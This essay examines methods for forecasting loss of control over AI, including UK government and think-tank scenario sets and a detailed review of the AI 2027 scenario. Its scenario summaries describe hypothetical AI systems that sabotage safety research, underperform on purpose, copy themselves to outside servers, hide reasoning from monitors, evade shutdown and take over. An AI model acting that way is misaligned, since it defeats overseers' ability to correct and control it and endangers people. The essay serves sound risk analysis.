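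If AI speeds up AI research, small errors in estimates from past data would lead to large errors in the forecast. The earlier sum for an intelligence explosion depends on *r*, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. The total is five years at *r* = 0.8 and ten at *r* = 0.9, so an analyst who estimated *r* at 0.85, give or take 0.05, could not say which to expect. Past values of *r* also come only from years when people did most of the research, and the worry is about what happens after that.

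Unlike the weather, people can react to forecasts. If a respected forecaster said that loss of control was likely by 2030, governments might tighten their rules and prove the forecast wrong. A company might instead speed up to reach the technology before a rival it trusted less. Ravetz and colleagues note that people answer calls for a pause by warning that China would get ahead, and presume that Chinese developers make the same argument to their own regulators.

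A set of scenarios can change what it describes. Wilkinson and Ramírez argue that climate scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reinforced the idea that countries must choose between the economy and the environment. They think that for about a decade this kept policymakers from seriously considering options that served both.

Test results may not show how an AI model will behave in real use. If engineers run an engine 1,000 times without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of runs, provided it behaves the same way on the test stand as in flight. A model that can tell a test from real use, as some apparently can, may break that condition. Its 1,000 clean results would then be evidence only of how it behaves when it detects a test.

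Fixes also make old data less useful. Developers often retrain and replace their models, so a record of incidents may describe a system that nobody runs any more. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that traditional hazard analysis works well when accidents come from broken parts, most behaviour is predictable, and the system doesn't learn or develop new capabilities. AI can violate all of these conditions.

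Past data can still guide parts of the analysis. Companies have good records of how often data centres lose power, staff fall for phishing emails and servers have the wrong settings. Ordinary risk analysis works for these problems, which can matter a great deal to whether a misbehaving agent gets out. Combining their rates into an overall probability of losing control would be a mistake, because there are no past data for the largest term, the behaviour of a more capable system.

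### Plausibility in place of probability

Without reliable odds, analysts need another way to choose between scenarios. Wilkinson and Ramírez propose that a scenario deserves attention if its chain of causes is plausible and the set it belongs to is relevant to the people using it, even if the scenario is unlikely or does not resemble the present.

Eidinow and Ramírez also think people have to build plausibility together, in conversation, and they compare the process to debugging software before its release. Suppose an analyst says that an AI agent escapes from a laboratory and survives on other people's computers. A colleague asks who pays for the computing. The analyst adds that the agent does freelance programming under a false name. The colleague asks how it gets paid without a bank account, and the analyst revises the story again. When both are satisfied, they take it to a bank fraud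 investigator, who may find a hole they missed.

This makes the standard stricter than "sounds believable", but it still depends on who takes part. Eidinow and Ramírez say that shared culture influences what people find plausible, so researchers in the same building may accept the same gap. They also report that one of the earliest meanings of "plausibility", from 1558, was a disposition to approve, and a good storyteller can win approval for almost any scenario.

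Adding detail to a scenario tends to make it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario needs five independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is only about 33%. Plausibility is therefore a poor way to judge which futures to expect, though it is a reasonable way to choose which ones to prepare for.

### Can anyone recognise a feral future in advance?

Ramírez and Ravetz concede in the 2011 paper that people recognise feral futures "often too late". Ravetz and colleagues are more hopeful and say that early recognition may let people stop or redirect events. Much of the theory's practical value depends on whether early recognition can do this.

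One of Ramírez and Ravetz's standard cases is the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, when an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an enormous spill. They describe an industry that seemed to have identified and accounted for every risk, until incompetence, greed and other causes undid its safeguards. One account at the time put the odds of the disaster at one in a million, but Resilience noted that deepwater drilling in US waters had already had many near misses.

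The Three Mile Island accident had a precedent too. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and survived, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

In both cases useful past data existed, but the people who needed it did not receive it or act on it. This is a serious problem for the theory, because calling such accidents feral suggests that past records were no longer a useful guide. Anyone who accepts the label too quickly may neglect the easier remedy of reporting near misses and making sure other operators read about them.

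Ramírez and Ravetz chose their examples afterwards from cases that had gone wrong, which also creates a selection problem. To find out whether the early signs are useful, someone would have to count the systems that showed the same signs and stayed under control. False alarms also do harm. Ravetz and colleagues compare AI companies' repeated doomsday statements to the boy who cried wolf, and mention the suspicion that such statements help to sell shares.

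Oxford Analytica's *'Feral futures' model helps manage risk* lists three recognition techniques: attending to "uncomfortable knowledge", hosting healthy criticism and inviting "the unthinkable". These may help an organisation notice trouble, but they include no threshold for deciding that a tame problem has become feral.

A test that is easier to check would be to write down the conditions under which a safety record was built and then watch for changes to them. If an agent has completed 500 runs without incident and without internet access, the record stops applying once someone connects it. This test would have caught the changes in mortgage lending but not the accident at Three Mile Island, where nobody had changed the plant in a way that should have alarmed the operators.

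### The safety engineers' alternative

Barrett and colleagues agree that counting the failures of parts is not enough for AI, since an accident can happen while every part does what its designers intended. They adapt STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an engineering method that does not need failure rates and treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process to keep it within set limits. An accident becomes possible when control fails and the process leaves those limits.

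STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns this into four steps, which can be tried on Three Mile Island.

1. **Losses and hazards.** Analysts name the outcomes they want to prevent, such as a ruined reactor, and the states that could lead to them, such as a core without enough cooling water.
2. **Control structure.** They draw who controls what. The operators command the pumps and valves, and gauges and lights tell them what is happening.
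3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be dangerous. Cutting back the emergency pumps is dangerous when water is escaping.
4. **Causes.** They ask why a controller might do this. The operators might believe that the valve is closed because the light reports the signal and not the valve's position.

An analyst could write all this down without knowing how often valves stick. That is easy to say with hindsight, but the method has the analyst ask the same questions about every command and gauge, so it relies less on someone having the right hunch. The method therefore weakens the case for moving straight from failure rates to scenario work.

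The method applies to AI fairly naturally. Barrett and colleagues try it on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They look for causes in the controller, the actuator that carries out its commands, the controlled process and the sensor. The AI can be either the controller or the controlled process. In a company that runs agents, a supervisor might leave an agent's passwords active because a dashboard lists the agent as idle, even though the dashboard shows only the tasks that people assigned. The light at Three Mile Island misled operators in a similar way.

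Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they cover a simple control system during operation and have not fully worked out cases with several AI agents, AI that modifies its own training, mixed human and AI controllers, or no single controller. They do not address alignment or whether a company should deploy a more capable system. They write that it is an open question whether the framework would work for AI as capable as people in all areas, with "no current evidential support".

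Those exclusions cover much of what worries people about advanced AI, as well as the July 2026 incident, in which agents coordinated with each other. For now, the engineering method is most useful for systems with an identifiable controller and limits that someone can write down. Without these, analysts must guess who or what will be in the control structure before they can draw it, and each guess leads to a different scenario.

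## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

Analysts don't know how capable AI will become, who will own it or how well people will control it, so they have to guess, and each added question multiplies the number of combinations. Five questions with two possible answers each give 32 futures. Few people would read 32 scenarios, and some would make no sense, so analysts need a way to discard most of the combinations and keep a few that differ in useful ways.

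The UK government has twice built a set of contrasting scenarios for AI, and explained its steps each time. The first set, from 2023, is in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The second, from June 2026, is in its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

### Choosing what to vary

The 2023 team first looked for critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly to the outcome but whose course is unknown. Desk research and workshops produced 27, including whether AI would improve itself, whether open-source models would compete with closed ones, and whether people could control the systems they built. The team grouped these into five broad uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.

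Experts thought it fairly certain that the most capable models would keep improving for a few years, that a handful of companies would stay at or near the front, and that AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation. The team therefore left these important changes off the list and assumed them in every scenario, much as Wack treated rain that had already fallen on the Ganges.

For each of the five uncertainties, the team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On the safety axis, either safety systems keep pace with AI, or they lag behind and people have put AI in charge of some critical systems because it is useful. The team called its axes an "unrealistically binary simplification" but needed them to keep the number of combinations manageable. It added the detail back when writing the stories.

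### Removing combinations that contradict themselves

Morphological analysis means listing the possible values of several factors and removing the combinations that contradict themselves. A small example has three factors with two values each: how much independence businesses give AI, how many jobs it replaces, and how well people control it.

| Independence | Jobs replaced | Control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
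| A lot | Many | Good | Keep |
| A lot | Many | Poor | Keep |
| A lot | Few | Good | Keep |
| A lot | Few | Poor | Keep |
| Little | Many | Good | Remove |
| Little | Many | Poor | Remove |
| Little | Few | Good | Keep |
| Little | Few | Poor | Keep |

AI that businesses rarely let act alone can't replace large numbers of workers, so "little independence" contradicts "many jobs replaced". Two of the eight combinations contain that pair, one with good control and one with poor control, and removing them leaves six.

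When every factor has two values, rejecting one contradictory pair of values removes a quarter of the combinations. With the five UK factors, that is 8 of the 32. The team removed 19 combinations, leaving 13. Two pairs can remove at most 16, so if the team had worked only with pairs, it would have had to reject at least three pairs.

Checking pairs saves no work on a problem this small, because five two-valued factors produce 40 pairs and only 32 combinations. It saves more as the problem grows. Nine two-valued factors give 144 pairs and 512 combinations, and six factors with five values each give 375 pairs and 15,625 combinations. People also find it easier to judge whether two things can coexist than to judge a whole world at once.

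Few real pairs contradict each other as plainly as the one in the table. The workshop experts mostly identified tendencies rather than contradictions. For example, they thought that open access went best with lower capability, because start-ups and open-source developers could catch up with the big companies if progress slowed. Yet one of the five resulting scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, had the highest score for both capability and open access. The Government Office for Science was right to keep it, because a set that allowed only the expected pairings would amount to a forecast with small variations.

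Experts then voted on the 13 remaining scenarios to choose five that were diverse and interesting. The team worked quickly to be ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and acknowledged that it may have missed some evidence and perspectives.

### The five scenarios of 2026

The team made a few changes to the uncertainties for the second set. Peer reviewers had pointed out that how widely people use AI and what it does to jobs are different questions, so the team added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty. It also scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5.

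The scores are relative to what the team thought plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford the best systems. A 5 for security means that AI acts as intended and that misuse is less frequent and less severe.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
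|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are approximate. For instance, the 2026 report gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution in an annex but a 3 in the main text. The same annex matches four of the scenarios to similar ones in the 2023 set and describes only Augmented Growth as new, so the team seems to have revised its earlier choices rather than sorted through thousands of new combinations.

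In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, data and current designs. Agents still surprise their operators, for example by deleting emails, but businesses give them little access or autonomy and the damage stays small.

In Augmented Growth, by 2030 AI can do most of what a remote worker can do. Dangerous incidents have pushed developers to make progress on safety and allied governments to agree on standards. People still review most of the work, although many of them can no longer do their jobs well when the AI fails.

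### Take-Off

From 2029 the leading systems in Take-Off outperform expert humans at nearly all cognitive tasks (capability 5). AI has automated AI research, and each generation of systems speeds up the development of the next. The systems learn continuously, rarely make mistakes, and coordinate with each other faster than people can follow.

American companies built the best systems and have merged into a partnership with the US government (distribution 2). The US government gets each new system first. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the UK, get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. Most outsiders who might notice something wrong with the newest system can therefore examine only an older one.

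The leading system has also developed goals during training that nobody intended, including resisting human control (security 1). It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy, and a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Staff see what look like isolated incidents and apply fixes that appear to work, but they can't check the system's reasoning, which has become too opaque.

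The low score for cooperation (1) helps explain why nobody stops. The US and China are in an arms race as tense as the Cold War, and both believe that even a small lead could leave the other side defenceless against cyberattack. People dismiss safety concerns and quickly put the AI in charge of critical systems (adoption 4).

Unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy booms, and only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs (displacement 5). People still sign off on major decisions, but most approve recommendations they struggle to understand. This gives the system more room to pursue its own goals.

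Under the UN panel's definition, this would count as a loss of control in 2030, since people can't reliably direct or constrain the system, though hardly anyone in the story knows it. Open harm appears only in a short outlook for the years up to 2040, in which the system could carry out cyberattacks, disrupt infrastructure or manipulate powerful people. The Government Office for Science writes that the most extreme case could threaten humanity's existence.

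### Control at lower capability

People lose control of some AI systems in the Open Frontier scenario, even though it has the lowest capability score. Many companies and countries have strong models, and anyone can download the open ones and remove their safeguards. Operators sometimes lose control of agents through misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread from one agent to another. Rogue systems then run many copies of themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown.

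AI is equally capable in Open Frontier and Slow Burn. The two scenarios differ in security because of who has the models and how much freedom those holders give them, so the capability score does not measure the danger.

Transformation Economy, by contrast, scores 4 for security because its systems generally do what their operators want. But businesses hand whole projects to agents, and human supervisors override them "less and less", which gradually erodes human influence over decisions. In the outlook to 2040, people will probably become more disempowered even if the systems stay secure.

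The security score doesn't reflect this loss, because nothing has malfunctioned. Someone who looked only at the score would put Transformation Economy among the safe futures. The invented government that could no longer change its benefits system would also score well on security until parliament tried to change it.

### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built its own set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and cut them to nine. To keep the factors as independent of each other as possible, it dropped those that mainly act through another factor or follow from one. For example, it excluded job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

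Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a fairly exact definition. Automated AI research counts as a "yes" if agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. A multilateral safety agreement counts if it includes at least 20 countries or regions, among them the US, the EU and China, and restricts the development of the most powerful models. Outsiders can dispute these definitions more easily than a score of 3 out of 5.

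Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations of answers. The team removed many of them by finding pairs and triplets of answers that seemed implausible together. For example, it ruled out an escalating US–China race without automated AI research because it doubted that governments would treat AI as a national security priority without very fast gains. That pair appears in 128 combinations. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and drafted each one year by year.

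The team also borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts comment on a question over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what others think. Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government sent written comments and took part in online discussions. The team excluded people who worked directly for AI companies, to avoid commercial influence.

The first draft assumed that an AI arms race between states would lead to acute conflict. Some of the experts thought that countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings.

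The finished version, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each:

- **The Plateau:** progress stalls, and open models become either a widely useful tool or a gift to criminals.
- **Big AI:** a few American companies dominate, and the endings concern their effect on work and their power over governments.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious AI incident slows development, followed by a controlled recovery or a shaky pause.
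- **Arms Race:** the US and China compete until they reach open war or an uneasy balance.
- **Take-off:** AI automates its own research, and the systems turn out to be either broadly friendly or only pretending.

The two endings of Take-off share a history until early 2030. By then AI runs entire organisations, and people approve its recommendations because it is nearly always right. The endings differ in whether the systems ever shared human goals, but nobody in the story can tell whether they did. Even in the friendlier ending, some people feel they are no longer in control, and AI systems sometimes use resources in ways that conflict with human interests.

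The UK and Centre sets have a lot in common, but this would be stronger evidence if the teams had worked separately. The Centre's team wrote that the first UK scenarios supported its choice of method. At least two people, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, advised on both the Centre's scenarios and the 2026 UK set.

### The two-by-two grid

Morphological analysis takes months and a lot of expert time. The two-by-two grid that Global Business Network promoted, with a story for each corner, is much quicker, but it works well only if neither of the two uncertainties largely determines the other.

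For loss of control, planners might vary the speed of AI progress (slow or fast) and the quality of the methods for controlling AI (weak or strong), which gives four scenarios. If progress is slow and the methods are strong, companies would have the time and tools to fix problems. Systems would change before anyone had finished testing them if progress is fast and the methods are weak. The four scenarios are easy to explain in a workshop and to remember.

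A grid with only those two factors can hide other important differences. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both have fairly rapid progress and good security, so they would fall in the same corner of the grid. But unemployment stays stable in the first and reaches recession levels in the second, and people keep much more influence in the first. A planner using only this grid would probably write one of these scenarios and miss the other.

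Some projects combine two pairs of axes. CEPS's *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (2025) used one pair for the world and another for the technology. The first pair covered whether AI governance would be coordinated or fragmented, and whether markets or governments would drive research. The second covered how quickly AI would improve, and whether it would automate or augment human work. The four axes give 16 combinations, few enough to discuss in a workshop.

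Özcan and colleagues built their five scenarios first, then placed them on a two-axis chart of how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, warning that the positions were only approximate. The chart helps readers compare the scenarios without limiting what they contain. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* takes a simpler approach, setting out four scenarios for how AI innovation could advance or slow down, as a baseline for analysing its effects.

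### What the axes hide

Any set of scenarios leaves out futures that its axes can't describe, and readers can easily miss these gaps. The security axis in the 2026 UK set, for example, combines whether AI obeys its owners with whether criminals misuse it. A country where AI obeys everyone, including many criminals, could score 2, and so could a country where AI regularly escapes its owners but criminals hardly use it. The two would need very different policies. The 2023 set put misuse under a different uncertainty, so the 2026 set lost a distinction that matters for control.

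Gaps also appear between the scenarios a team chooses. The only 2026 scenario with a 5 for capability has a 1 for security, so the set includes no future in which people build AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything and keep it under control. The 2023 set came closer with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety, but the team lowered the safety score to 1 when it turned that scenario into Take-Off. Policymakers who use the new set can't examine what would determine whether people keep control of such a system. A two-by-two grid with capability and security as its axes would at least have required a scenario with both high capability and high security.

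Filters can also exclude plausible futures. The Centre for Future Generations reasoned that misalignment matters less if AI hasn't automated AI research, because the systems are less likely to become highly capable. This filter could easily exclude a future like Open Frontier, in which AI only speeds up research but rogue systems still evade shutdown. The team also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less useful to policymakers.

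Another filter may have removed more than the team intended. The team assumed that, without an international agreement, one developer could not be a full year ahead of everyone while the US lead over China was less than a year. But both could be true if the leading developer were Chinese, so the filter also removed futures in which China is well ahead. Mistakes like this are easy to make with hundreds of combinations, which is a good reason to publish the rules, as the Centre did.

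### Leaving out the government's response

Both UK sets are "policy off", meaning that the UK government does nothing new in any of the scenarios. If a scenario already included a licensing law, officials couldn't use it to find out how the world would go without one, or compare the law with an alternative. Leaving out new policies also keeps the team from having to guess which ones would work.

The drawback is that the scenarios leave out government action, although the Government Office for Science conceded in its first report that it is implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. The 2023 team also avoided largely favourable scenarios because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require intervention. The 2026 team added Augmented Growth partly to give a more balanced picture.

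The missing government response matters a great deal for loss of control. After a frightening incident, a government might restrict access to computing power, order companies to shut systems down or require outside inspections. These are some of the main ways people could regain control, and the UK scenarios can't show the UK trying any of them. In Take-Off, mass protests against AI achieve nothing.

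The rule is also hard to follow consistently. Other governments do act in the 2026 scenarios, with China nationalising its AI sector and the US forming its partnership with companies. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes nations, which include the UK, help to establish shared safety standards, and the UK could hardly do this without a policy. This most favourable scenario is therefore hard to use to test whether the UK should join such standards, because the UK apparently already has.

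The Centre for Future Generations let governments respond in its scenarios and made an international agreement one of its nine factors. Its Diplomacy scenario can therefore explore what happens after an incident frightens people into slowing down. But readers who disagree about how well such an agreement would work may reject the whole story.

### Why there are no likelihoods

The Government Office for Science excluded estimates of likelihood from the scope of its 2026 report, which treats AI as a case of deep uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there.

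Probabilities are also awkward to assign to the UK scenarios because the scenarios can overlap, and the team expects the real future to mix elements of several or move from one to another. The probabilities of a set of outcomes should add up to 100% only if exactly one of them will happen. If open models were everywhere in 2030, as in Open Frontier, and unemployment were as high as in Transformation Economy, nobody could say which scenario had come true or score a forecast that gave one of them 30%.

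Forecasters could give odds for specific events, such as an AI system evading shutdown for more than a month by 2030, instead of choosing between whole scenarios.

Millett's objection that people favour some scenarios anyway applies here too. Other readers may assume that five scenarios of similar length are equally likely, and so give Take-Off a 20% chance, which nobody on the team has claimed.

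The 2026 report also contains some judgements about likelihood, though it doesn't attach them to scenarios. According to its key findings, a few large companies are expected to go on dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, whereas in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at the frontier by then. Readers can infer that the team considers this part of Open Frontier less likely than the alternative, but not how much less likely.

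## Writing one trajectory in detail

Analysts who write one dated scenario instead of several have more room to explain how each event leads to the next. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues did this in *AI 2027* (2025), which follows a fictional American company through 2027, nearly month by month, and ends with its AI either killing almost everyone or helping to found a world government. They wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to judge the story as a forecast.

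### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It predicted $100 million training runs, sweeping controls on chip exports and models that reason step by step in text. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander noted that the US restricted chip exports in late 2022, not mid-2024 as the scenario had predicted, and that the predicted rise in AI propaganda never came. Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*.

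Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present and wrote the story up to mid-2025. They then asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times until they had a version they found plausible.

For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They also drew on Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems. The exercises start in the story's April 2027, because the team thought later events were much harder to predict. Players reached very different results from that same starting point. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page mentions games in which the AI followed human intentions, others in which it was misaligned,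 and a few that ended in a third world war.

The authors weren't aiming for a particular ending, and the first one they reached was a catastrophe. They then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. According to the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*, this was harder because they were trying to get from a difficult situation to a good outcome. They therefore reasoned differently about the two endings, asking what would happen next for the first and what would most likely happen if people stayed in control for the second.

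### From coding agents to automated research

The fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5× means OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5× | AI quickly solves well-specified coding problems |
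| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3× | Each researcher manages a team of AI systems |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4× | AI codes better than the best human engineers |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10× | Most of the staff can no longer contribute usefully |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50× | Each copy is better at AI research than any person |

The multiplier rises more slowly than AI labour. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress only quadruples, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and the company lacks the computing power to run enough experiments. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, so even June's 10× multiplier speeds up overall progress by only about 5×.

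China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in 2026, and its leader responds by nationalising AI research around one company, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The theft keeps DeepCent close behind OpenBrain, and the close race later makes people reluctant to stop.

### A model with hidden aims

OpenBrain mostly trains Agent-4 to succeed at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but the graders can't tell honest claims from claims that only look honest, except in areas where answers are easy to check. The training therefore leaves Agent-4 with aims its developers didn't choose. Kokotajlo and colleagues summarise these roughly as continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown.

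People can't see these aims in its reasoning. Earlier models reasoned in English, but from Agent-3 onwards the models pass long strings of numbers back to themselves, which carry far more information but can't be read by people. Agent-4 sabotages the small part of safety research that might expose it. It also plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility.

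The safety team then finds two clues. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some safety research, as if they had been using some of their ability to do it badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also indicate that it often thinks about deception and takeover, though these probes are known to give false alarms. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October 2027, and government officials join OpenBrain's executives on an Oversight Committee. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 when the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

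### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins over the committee and much of the government by giving excellent advice. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems persuade their governments to replace them with one jointly designed AI, which secretly serves the aims of the two systems. In 2030, when people are in the way of its factories, this AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

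In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Researchers then question isolated copies about the same work, and their contradictory answers give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so people can spot any plotting. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20×, compared with 70× for Agent-4. To make up for this, the US government forces rival American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%.

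OpenBrain then uses each model to help build and check the next, up to the superintelligent Safer-4. There is no war with China, most people become rich, and a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AI. The scenario leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power.

Only two committee votes separate the endings at the branch point, but the second ending also needs the safety research to work within a few months. The AI Futures Project calls that ending's technical assumptions optimistic. By April 2028 the researchers can't keep up with Safer-4 and rely on a safety case and tests that AI systems mostly wrote. If Safer-4 were misaligned, they would find out too late. Readers know only from the narration that Safer-4 is on humanity's side, and nobody inside the story can be as sure.

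### Most likely year and median year

Despite its title, *AI 2027* considered it more likely than not that the key events would come after 2027. That year was the mode, the most likely single year, but the median, the date by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened, was later. The median can fall after the mode when a few early years are fairly likely and a long tail of later years is also possible.

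Suppose a forecaster gives an invention a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 46% later or never. The single most likely year is 2027, but the chance that it has arrived doesn't pass 50% until 2029. The forecaster sees a 75% chance that the invention won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

The authors' forecasts for a superhuman coder followed the same pattern, with medians from 2028 to 2030 and modes from 2027 to 2028. A superhuman coder is an AI that does any coding task as well as the best engineer at an AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten, they left the date alone because he still thought 2027 was the most likely year and because changing it "would be annoying". Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly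 an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he would expect slower progress about four times out of five.

The authors estimated the speed of events within 2027 separately. In the story, AI goes from being able to mostly do a research engineer's job to beating people at everything in about a year. That was roughly the authors' median, but they thought it could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

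### What the detail buys

A vague claim that AI will soon automate research is hard to argue with. *AI 2027* contains numbers that readers can check and change. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. The authors start from 30 minutes in their forecast and put the requirement for a superhuman coder at a little over a year. With a working year of 2,000 hours, that is about 12 doublings. They assume that the first doubling takes four months and that each one is 15% easier than the last. If 15% easier means 15% quicker, the total is:

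4 × (1 − 0.85¹²) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 23 months

Counting 23 months from April 2025, when the story was published, gives March 2027, the month in which Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder. This calculation simplifies the model behind the story, but it shows where the date comes from. If every doubling took four months, the total would be 48 months and the superhuman coder would arrive in spring 2029.

The authors had reasons for the speed-up. For instance, they thought the gap in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks was smaller than the gap between one-day and two-day tasks, and they expected AI to do some of the research. A reader who rejects these reasons can see that the disagreement amounts to two years.

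The next stage, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, would take people alone an estimated 3.5 years. In the forecast, AI speeds up the work 5× at the start and 25× by the end, which cuts the time to about four months. If AI sped up the work by half as much throughout, this stage would take about eight months, which might give the safety team time to finish its tests.

Detail also makes it possible to check a forecast's accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025, and that 10,000 people would protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. As of October 2026, readers can test only the opening chapters, because the decisive steps are set in 2027 and later.

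Writing a story in order can also expose gaps. While working on a later scenario, the team wanted the US and China to agree to pause development before either had a superhuman coder. They realised that neither country could reliably check that the other had stopped, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. They went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

### Twenty steps at 90%

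As in the earlier five-step example, every added step makes the whole story less likely. If each of 20 steps has a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all 20 happen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 80% a step, it is about 1%. *AI 2027* contains far more than 20 claims, and its authors would be very surprised if all of them came true.

A defender can reply that the steps are correlated. For example, if AI progress is fast enough to produce a superhuman coder in 2027, a superhuman researcher soon afterwards becomes more likely. Suppose the steps are equally likely to be all easy, with a 98% chance each, or all harder, with an 82% chance each. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all 20 happen rises to about 34%.

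That reply works only if 90% is the chance of each step on its own. If it is the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, the 12% already includes the correlation. Forecasters should therefore say which they mean. A writer who has just described steps 1 to 9 will probably assume they have happened when estimating step 10.

Many stories can also share an outcome. China might fail to steal Agent-2, and the race could still end badly. If the original story had a 12% chance and five different stories with the same ending had 6% each, the ending would have a 42% chance. The AI Futures Project has written some of these variants, including *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind. But many stories can also lead to good outcomes, and one detailed story doesn't show whether good or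 bad outcomes are more likely.

Finally, a story can stand for a class of similar futures, so many of its details don't have to come true. AI 2027 describes the exact contract that the Pentagon uses to hire OpenBrain, but a footnote explains that this detail is there only for specificity. The AI's unreadable reasoning matters much more. AI 2027 says that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still thought in mostly faithful English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". If only six of the 20 steps matter to the outcome, the class has a 53% chance at the same 90% per step.

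This is the best of the three replies but also the easiest to abuse. A writer who waits until after the events to say which steps were essential can claim that almost anything fits the class. *AI 2027* marks only some of its details as replaceable, so critics and defenders can still disagree about what would refute it.

Sceptics, too, have to compare futures described in about the same detail, whether two broad outcomes or two specific stories. "People will keep control of AI" covers an enormous number of futures, so it will naturally look likelier than one detailed story about losing control.

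### Testing policies by writing the story

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project turned the method into a test for policy proposals. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether everyone involved has already done whatever best serves their own interests. If the writer can't produce such a story, the policy is probably flawed.

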